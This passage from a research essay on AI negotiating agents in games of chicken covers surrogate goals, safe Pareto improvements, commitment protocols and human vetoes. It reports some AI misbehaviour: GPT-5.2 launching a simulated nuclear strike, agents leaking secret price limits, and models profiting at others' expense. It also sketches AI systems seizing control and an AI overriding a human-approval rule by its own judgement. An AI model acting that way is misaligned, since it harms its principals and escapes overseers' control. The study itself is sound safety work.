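Yielding is better only when *p*, the chance that the opponent stands firm, is above 60 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent in the aircraft version. A point was worth two cents, and standing firm against a firm opponent earned 40 cents less than yielding. A player who thought the AI was 70 per cent likely to yield could expect 70 points from standing firm and 55 from yielding. Anyone who cared only about money should have stood firm against people as well, yet many yielded to them. Players seem to have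 been more considerate towards other people than towards the machine.

The tougher treatment hurt the machine's side more than it helped the people. If the AI yielded 69 per cent of the time, as people did with each other, its average payoff would fall from 59 points to about 50. The people's average would rise only from 59 to 61, because they would clash with the AI more often. If the disaster were as bad as the aircraft maker's, the same behaviour would be ruinous for both sides.

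How people treat AI agents also seems to depend on where they live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, but not chicken, with 600 people in Japan. These participants cooperated with the AI as much as with other people and felt much the same about exploiting either, while Americans felt bad only about exploiting humans.

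Opponents may not treat a company's AI agent more considerately just because it acts for people. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes a study in which a language model made decisions for a person. The other players showed less trust, fairness and cooperation, and everybody ended up worse off. Players who weren't sure whether an AI was involved behaved normally. A company that uses an AI agent may therefore do better if its suppliers can't tell whether they are writing to a person or an AI.

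Other experiments suggest that an agent's behaviour can improve how people treat it. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), between 60 and 80 per cent of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was a person or an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At first they cooperated with it about as much as people do with each other.

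*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared selfish, cooperative and fair agents in an experiment with 1,152 people. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. They sometimes broke promises to cooperate, as people did, yet they drew more cooperation than the purely cooperative agents. This looks a little like the policy of occasional refusal, but the paper attributes the fair agents' success to establishing a norm of cooperation, not deterrence. Breaking a promise in these games is also much less risky than refusing to yield in chicken.

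Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and governments advertise it as always benevolent. A company takes the same risk if it tells suppliers that its purchasing agent will never walk away from a deal.

### Driverless cars and people who step out

In everyday traffic, people already face cautious machines, with real danger on both sides. Karpus and colleagues ask whether a driver in a queue who would let a person in from a side road would also let in an empty driverless car.

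Only some conflicts on the road are games of chicken, such as when a pedestrian steps in front of a moving car. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues describe two cars meeting at a narrow gap beside a broken-down truck. They treat this as a prisoner's dilemma because if both cars push on, both have to brake and lose time, but nobody gets hurt.

People often wait at a crossing even when they have the right of way, because a human driver may be distracted, drunk or aggressive. In 2016 the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued that people could step out whenever they like in front of a driverless car that is sure to stop. The cars would then make slow progress in busy streets, so some travellers might prefer a human driver.

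Suppose that, for a pedestrian, being hit by a car is 100,000 times as bad as waiting to cross. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 100,000. The pedestrian would wait for a human driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times, but would step out in front of an automated car that fails once in a million. In theory, the automated car could deter pedestrians by very rarely refusing to stop, but in practice no manufacturer could program a car to run people over at random.

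In 2018 work on driverless vehicles, Charles Fox and colleagues modelled two road users approaching the same spot as a game of "sequential chicken". The players move in small steps, and at each step both choose whether to go fast or slow. Each wants to get through quickly, but a crash is far worse than a delay. In the model's solution, both slow down with some probability at each step, and a small chance of a crash remains. A car that removed this chance entirely would have to give way to everyone who knew about it. The group also had volunteers play the game, first on a board and then by walking towards each other. The worst that could happen was a bump, so we can infer little from their willingness to risk a collision about how they would behave in front of a car.

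The evidence from real streets for Millard-Ball's prediction is mixed. In a 2016 study, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat, so that the car appeared to be driving itself, and watched how pedestrians reacted. Most behaved much as they would around an ordinary car. But they were meeting such a car for the first time and had no reason to be sure it would stop. Their behavior could change with regular encounters, particularly because cars in one fleet run similar software and a pedestrian who tests one learns something about the others.

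Some people do take advantage of the cars' caution. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a driverless Waymo taxi and harassed the woman inside while the car waited. The passenger was in effect the principal, and the caution of her delegate, the car, left her stuck. Incidents like this don't establish how often such exploitation happens. The cars are also not always as cautious as the theory assumes. A *Washington Post* columnist who tried a crossing in San Francisco in 2024 found that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for him.

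Surveys, laboratory games and street observations have different limits. A survey can describe a nuclear war, but respondents lose nothing by giving a brave answer. A laboratory game pays real money, but its disaster may cost only 40 cents. On the street the danger is real, but an observer can't tell whether a pedestrian stepped out because the car had no driver or would have done so anyway. To help separate these explanations, researchers could send the disguised driver down the same street every day for several months, in costume on some days and in plain view on others. They could then compare how often regular pedestrians stepped out.

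In 2025 Waymo told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had made its cars more assertive because excessive caution was a handicap in busy cities. Other drivers gain less by pushing in when a car takes its turn sooner, but this does little to deter a pedestrian who knows the car will still brake for anyone in its path.

In October 2025 Tesla introduced a setting called "Mad Max" for its driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise. The setting makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often. Other drivers can't see which setting a Tesla is using, so the name alone gives them no reason to yield.

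## Tests of remedies and rules for delegating

Like a more assertive car, a more assertive negotiator is harder to exploit but more likely to end up in a damaging conflict. Some researchers have therefore tried to reduce the damage when a threat fails, without changing the delegate's firmness. Their best-developed idea is the surrogate goal, an extra goal given to the delegate so that opponents threaten something whose loss doesn't hurt the principal.

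### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers. So Bob instructs his agent beforehand to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

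The agent has to care equally about burnt money and advertisements. If it cared less about burnt money, Alice would keep threatening advertisements, and if it cared more, she could get more out of Bob than before. Even if it cares equally about both, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat of burning money. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but an opponent who ignored the surrogate goal would then face a tougher agent than Bob intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead assumes that Alice switches whenever the harmless threat would be cheaper for her to carry out. Bob could arrange this, for instance, by having his agent treat the burning of $95 like $100 of advertisements.

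Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the new threat. She knows Bob doesn't care about her money, so she may suspect that his agent will ignore the new threat, and she may go back to the old one.

A surrogate goal limits the harm from threats that opponents carry out, but the delegate concedes as often as before. In the aircraft case, suppose a bound supplier responded to a refusal by burning its own money instead of closing the line, so that the principal lost nothing instead of 90. A delegate that always yields would still get 0. If a tenth of suppliers are bound whatever happens, a delegate that refuses bound suppliers just over 5 per cent of the time would get 4.5 instead of 4.1.

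The supplier seems unlikely to make that switch, though. Its layoffs threaten the delegate because they might really stop production, and by then the supplier may no longer control the outcome. Surrogate goals fit extortion, where someone accepts a loss to do harm, much better than they fit a contest in which both sides risk the same disaster.

### Teaching a model to mind burnt money

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving a language model this surrogate goal. Each of their 101 scenarios came with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They ran each version 20 times and checked whether the model gave in to both equally often.

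The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. In the main version, GPT-3.5 was trained on 69 scenarios to answer threats to burn money with the answers it had already given to ordinary threats, and it was tested on 32 scenarios.

The third method split the job into three conversations. In the first, the model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, the model rewrote that threat as an ordinary one in the second conversation. In the third, it answered the rewritten scenario, with neither the original nor any mention of surrogate goals in the prompt. The separation matters because the model might refuse more readily if the prompt showed that nobody would get hurt. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5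 to do the rewriting.

A good method must also leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was using this as a threat, such as an art installation that burns banknotes. An agent that tried to save the banknotes would waste its principal's time.

| Method | Match between answers to the two kinds of threat | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
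|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10 points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three conversations | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's. The other methods had little or no effect on those scores. The three conversations worked better than the prompt with or without the extra fine-tuning, and Oesterheld and colleagues prefer them overall. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers could score it on only 55 scenarios.

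The researchers fine-tuned these models in April 2024, and current models would probably detect and rewrite threats more reliably. A more serious limit is that nobody played Alice and chose which threat to make, so the results show that a model can treat the two kinds of threat alike, not that an opponent would switch. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real target of hostile advertising might run its own advertisements, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burnt money would be. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would test the idea far more directly.

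### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how delegates bargain that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the delegates would have played before. (A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.)

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* why agreeing on a fair outcome in advance, which sounds simpler, may fail in chicken. If each player expects the other to yield anyway, both see tossing a coin to decide who yields as a loss. A player who doesn't expect the other to yield still has a reason to pretend otherwise.

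Their solution changes the payoffs without changing the contest. They start from a game of chicken in which the second player can also concede completely. This gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose it without a share of the 8, because ordinary yielding always gives it a higher payoff. But 8 is more than the players' combined payoff from any other outcome, so both can gain by sharing it.

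The players make a binding agreement to write down "stand firm" or "yield" in a symbolic round, and then to act on the result in a prescribed way:

| What the players write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First stands firm, second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First yields, second stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

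If only the first player writes "stand firm", the second concedes completely and the first pays it 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write it, they draw lots. They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both yield, for an average of −2 each.

Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives don't change. With or without the agreement, yielding is better when the chance that the other side will stand firm is above one in six. The players should therefore make the same choices as they would without it, and neither ends up worse off whatever they choose.

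The aircraft maker and its supplier have no such spare option. When either firm wins 10 and the other gets 0, they have shared out everything there is, so neither can do better without the other doing worse. Any rescaling that keeps both of those outcomes fixed must also leave the disaster at −90.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can remove this obstacle in nearly any game that isn't a pure contest over a fixed total. The players sell the outsider a contract whose payout depends on what they write in the symbolic round. In the aircraft case, the firms could promise to keep the line open whatever happened. If both wrote "stand firm", they would split the disputed sum and each pay the outsider 95, leaving each at −90 as before. In the mixed equilibrium, both write "stand firm" in one of every 361 contests on average, so the contract is worth about 0.53. If the firms sold it for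 that price and split the proceeds, each firm's average payoff would rise from 4.74 to 5.

The line would never close, but a firm that lost the gamble would still have to pay 95. The outsider would profit whenever the talks broke down, so both firms would want to be sure that it could not influence the talks.

### How a renegotiation program works

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement adds a clause to the way a delegate already bargains. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A would demand 50 per cent of the say and B 80 per cent. If they fail to agree, each will try to seize control, and B will set off a doomsday device. Each submits a program to bargain for it, and the programs can read each other. They then proceed as follows:

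1. Each program checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the first program bargains exactly as it would have without the clause.
2. If both are, they still make their original demands of 50 and 80 per cent.
3. If those demands were compatible, the programs would carry them out and stop.
4. Since they add up to 130 per cent, each program proposes one or more outcomes that would be better for both sides than the conflict. Both might propose that each side try to seize control without the doomsday device.
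5. If the proposals match, the programs adopt that outcome. If not, the original conflict goes ahead.

The result is still a fight, but neither side has had to lower its demand or agree on what would be fair.

However, making conflict less damaging may tempt both sides to demand more. Suppose the aircraft maker and supplier agree that if both stand firm, an arbitrator will keep the line open on terms that leave each with 0. If the other side yields, a company now gets 10 by standing firm and 5 by yielding; if the other side stands firm, it gets 0 either way. Both sides therefore stand firm and get 0, whereas they averaged 4.74 in the mixed equilibrium. The agreement helps only if both keep bargaining as though they would still lose 90 in a clash.

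The Center accepts this objection and expects agents to refuse to take part unless they can see that taking part doesn't encourage higher demands. It has not settled how they would check this. One test is whether an agent makes the same demands of those who use the clause and those who don't. A stricter test is whether it would have made the same demands if it had never expected anyone to use the clause. This would be very hard to verify if a company had spent years training its agent knowing that failed talks would do little harm.

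The two sides must also choose the same improvement. If one prefers an arbitrator and the other a temporary contract, they are bargaining again. Each side can partly solve this by offering a set of fallbacks, none of which leaves the other side better off than if it had conceded in full. This makes a match more likely without rewarding anyone for provoking a clash, but the proof relies on assumptions that the Center is still examining.

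A third difficulty is that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. Otherwise, whoever sets the demands already knows that the threats will be harmless and has little reason to be moderate. An aircraft maker that binds its agent to a price before thinking of a surrogate goal may be too late.

Even a sensible safety rule can prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed the humans, nobody could approve the change. The Center would allow an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted. But the AI would then have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, which is the kind of decision the rule was meant to prevent.

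### Commitments that wait and commitments that need consent

Delayed commitments are meant to make commitment races less deadly. Under the proposed "boomerang" protocol, every commitment goes into a shared register and becomes binding only after a fixed delay. The proposal includes a worked example but no experiment. Suppose Alice commits to stand firm one second into a game of chicken, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. During the next minute, each can still withdraw. They submit sealed decisions, so neither can bluff by announcing a decision early. Only Bob, who committed second, can make his decision depend on the other's, so he chooses to withdraw unless Alice does. Alice keeps her commitment, Bob withdraws, and they don't crash.

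The protocol was designed for games of chicken, but it doesn't protect a slow delegate from exploitation. The delegate that commits first still wins, and the slower delegate's principal gets 0 instead of −90. The protocol also requires everyone to use the register. A supplier that signs a forfeit agreement with its own bank has committed outside the system, and a supplier that wants a reputation for ruthlessness may refuse to withdraw even when it committed second.

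In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to commit to joint plans. Each agent proposes its own next move, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the resulting plan. If all commit, they must carry it out; otherwise each is free to choose its own move. The agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game of contributing to a common fund, where groups of up to ten accepted joint plans more than 99 per cent of the time. In a repeated game where one player's gain in each round was a loss for the other, agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns.

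Taking turns would also suit two firms that expect to fight over a contract every year. But Zhu and colleagues did not test chicken, where one of their reassuring results would be alarming. When a partner always proposes to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents reject the plan and defect too. The equivalent response in chicken would be to stand firm against a partner that always stands firm, and the two would crash.

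*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four remedies using six language models. Under repetition, the same players meet again. Under reputation, each player meets new partners but can see their records. A mediator publishes its plan, and players can let it move for them. A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. The models themselves proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which to use.

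In the scores below, 0 is what a player gets if everybody defects and 1 is what it gets if everybody cooperates:

| Remedy | Average | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 (GPT-4o) | 0.14 (GPT-5.2) |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | 0.09 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) | 0.32 (Qwen3 30B) |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | 0.20 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) | 0.40 (Qwen3 30B) |
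| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 (GPT-4o) | 0.65 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 (GPT-4o) | 0.87 (Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning) |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.45 (GPT-4o) | 1.14 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) |

Contracts raised the average score most, but the gains were uneven. A score above 1 means that a model did better than it would have if everyone had cooperated, so it was probably profiting at others' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice under contracts, averaged only 0.56, though with a wide margin of error. A company could join a system that makes agents better off as a group and still find that its own agent lost out.

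The four games behind these scores were the prisoner's dilemma and three others in which self-interest also leads players away from cooperation. None of the games was chicken, but Tewolde and colleagues prove a general result that covers it. Each remedy can sustain an outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, though the proof for reputation requires the fuller records. In the aircraft game, an even split gives each side 5, more than the 4.74 from the mixed equilibrium. But a supplier that expects to win 10 by standing firm has no reason to accept a contract that gives it 5. Tewolde says in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that tests against deceptive and exploitative opponents are still under way.

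Cobben and colleagues tested remedies on chicken, where messages and contracts led to more crashes. Across their six games, a trusted mediator worked best, raising the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points, compared with 3 for contracts.

A mediator can work in chicken much as a traffic light does. It privately tells one player, chosen at random, to stand firm and the other to yield. Both do best to obey, because the player told to yield would crash if it stood firm and the player told to stand firm would do worse by yielding. Each averages 5 in the aircraft game, the same as from an even split, which isn't stable by itself. But if the supplier is already bound to stand firm and the mediator tells the delegate to do the same, obeying causes the disaster. Mediators prevent accidents between players willing to follow them, but they don't stop a determined exploiter.

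### How much authority to give the delegate

A principal that can't rely on outside institutions can still restrict what its delegate may do, most simply by limiting how much the delegate can concede. A shopkeeping agent with no authority to give away stock could not have handed a PlayStation to reporters, however convincing their forged documents. But if the opponent really can't back down, a delegate that can't concede has no way to avoid the disaster.

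Partial authority is a compromise. If the aircraft maker's agent can give up at most 4 of the disputed 10, no threat from a supplier can make it give up more. But a supplier that knows the limit will demand exactly 4, and a supplier already committed to demanding all 10 will still shut down the production line unless the agent can refer the decision to someone else.

A secret limit is harder for an opponent to aim at, but language models are poor at keeping such secrets. The house-selling agents, for example, revealed their minimum prices. A company would do better to keep the figure out of the agent's instructions and have a separate program approve or block each deal. It should also restrict the number of offers, because a supplier can work out the limit from which offers the program approves. If the limit is between 0 and 100 and the program answers honestly, a supplier can find it to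 within one unit in seven tries by halving the range each time.

However, a limit can't deter opponents who don't know about it, so it makes sense for a company to publish how its agent responds to threats and commitments but keep secret the most it would pay.

### Refusing at random, or holding out for a while

Occasionally refusing bound suppliers removes the incentive to bind, but it means deliberately accepting some disasters. If a tenth of suppliers are bound regardless and the delegate refuses them 5 per cent of the time, about one negotiation in 200 ends with a closed line.

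The company should make the random draw outside the language model. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes identified one move as best whatever the others did, but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". A model that randomises when it has no reason to can't be relied on to refuse one time in twenty. If a separate program made the draws, an auditor could also check that they were fair.

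In a contest where the risk rises gradually, the delegate may not need a random draw. Suppose each round of standing firm carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and the delegate announces that it will hold out against any bound supplier for three rounds and then concede. The total risk is 5.9 per cent, so binding is worth about 4.1 to the supplier, less than the 5 it could get from a split. The shared risk therefore deters the supplier from binding itself, as the random draw would, and no manager has to order the line to close.

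This rule is probably easier to explain to shareholders and for suppliers to believe. But it costs slightly more than the minimum random refusal, and it fails if the supplier can make the early rounds safe for itself. It also requires the delegate to concede when it said it would. If the delegate stays for a fourth round because the supplier looks tired, the company no longer controls the risk it chose to take.

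### Human approval before the risk rises

A principal can require a person's approval before the delegate does anything that raises the shared risk. This guards against a delegate that gambles when it is losing. Under such a rule, GPT-5.2 would have needed a person's approval for its nuclear strike on the last turn of the simulated minerals dispute. A manager may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that the supplier's bank is about to step in.

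Letting a manager overrule the agent weakens its commitment to refuse. Suppose the agent refuses bound suppliers 6 per cent of the time, which is enough to make binding unprofitable, but a manager overrules half of the refusals. Suppliers that know about the overruling see only a 3 per cent chance of refusal, so binding is worth 7 to them instead of 4. The company could compensate by having the agent refuse 12 per cent of the time, if suppliers believed that the manager would still overrule only half of the refusals. If the manager always steps in to prevent disaster, the agent in effect always yields.

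A human veto can stop a disaster once it is close, but it also gives opponents more reason to bring one close. The veto is worth having when a disaster would be intolerable, or when many opponents are committed to their position and no policy would deter them. It is worth less against suppliers that study the company first.

The company also has to decide what the agent should do while it waits for an answer from someone at the company. If the supplier is laying off workers, the risk rises every day, so waiting has the same effect as standing firm. At 2 per cent a day, the risk reaches 5.9 per cent over a three-day weekend. An agent that yields when nobody answers avoids this, but gives suppliers a reason to apply pressure on public holidays. Somebody with authority to decide should therefore be on call whenever such a contract is open.

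### Trials before deployment

A company can test how its delegate responds to pressure before its suppliers find out. It would need at least four scripted opponents: one that is willing to split, one that proves it has bound itself, one that never yields, and one that feigns recklessness but backs down when the risk reaches its limit. The delegate shouldn't know which opponent it is facing. The test should measure how much the delegate earns for the company against each opponent, rather than how often it reaches a deal.

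Trials against copies of the same model overstate performance. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss. Models might also behave better if they noticed that they were being tested. The researchers looked for signs of such awareness in ten models' written reasoning and found very few, with an average score of 0.34 per cent. A purchasing agent tested with one theatrical threat after another might more easily notice that it was being tested.

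The main drawback of testing is the number of trials it takes. If the agent causes a disaster once in 200 negotiations, the company needs about 600 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. It has to repeat them whenever it changes the model or the instructions. It should also let some of the test opponents study earlier trials, because real suppliers will share what they learn about the agent.

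### Human control of nuclear launch

For governments, the most extreme question about human approval is whether AI may launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes two limits on automated launch. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In late 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

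These limits rule out the kind of automatic threat that Schwartz and Horowitz described to their British respondents. A state that follows them gives up whatever credibility such a threat would add, but someone can still call off a launch after a false alarm.

AI Frontiers argues that the two presidents gave up little, because no leader would hand over the most important decision of his life. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, has the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

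This is good evidence that leaders don't trust a machine's judgement with nuclear weapons. But a leader could distrust the machine and still want an enemy to believe that nobody can stop it, which is the appeal of precommitment. AI Frontiers notes that laws can change and that governments can ignore them. The agreement between the presidents is most likely to come under strain in a crisis, when one side wants to make its threats believable.

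Human control also needs time. Traditional command systems give leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide on a response. According to AI Frontiers, manoeuvring hypersonic weapons that avoid early detection could cut this to less than ten minutes. A president with five minutes still has a veto, but may have to rely on whatever assessment is on the screen. Even with a human in the loop, an AI system could write that assessment, or recommend in the preceding days how far to push the other side.
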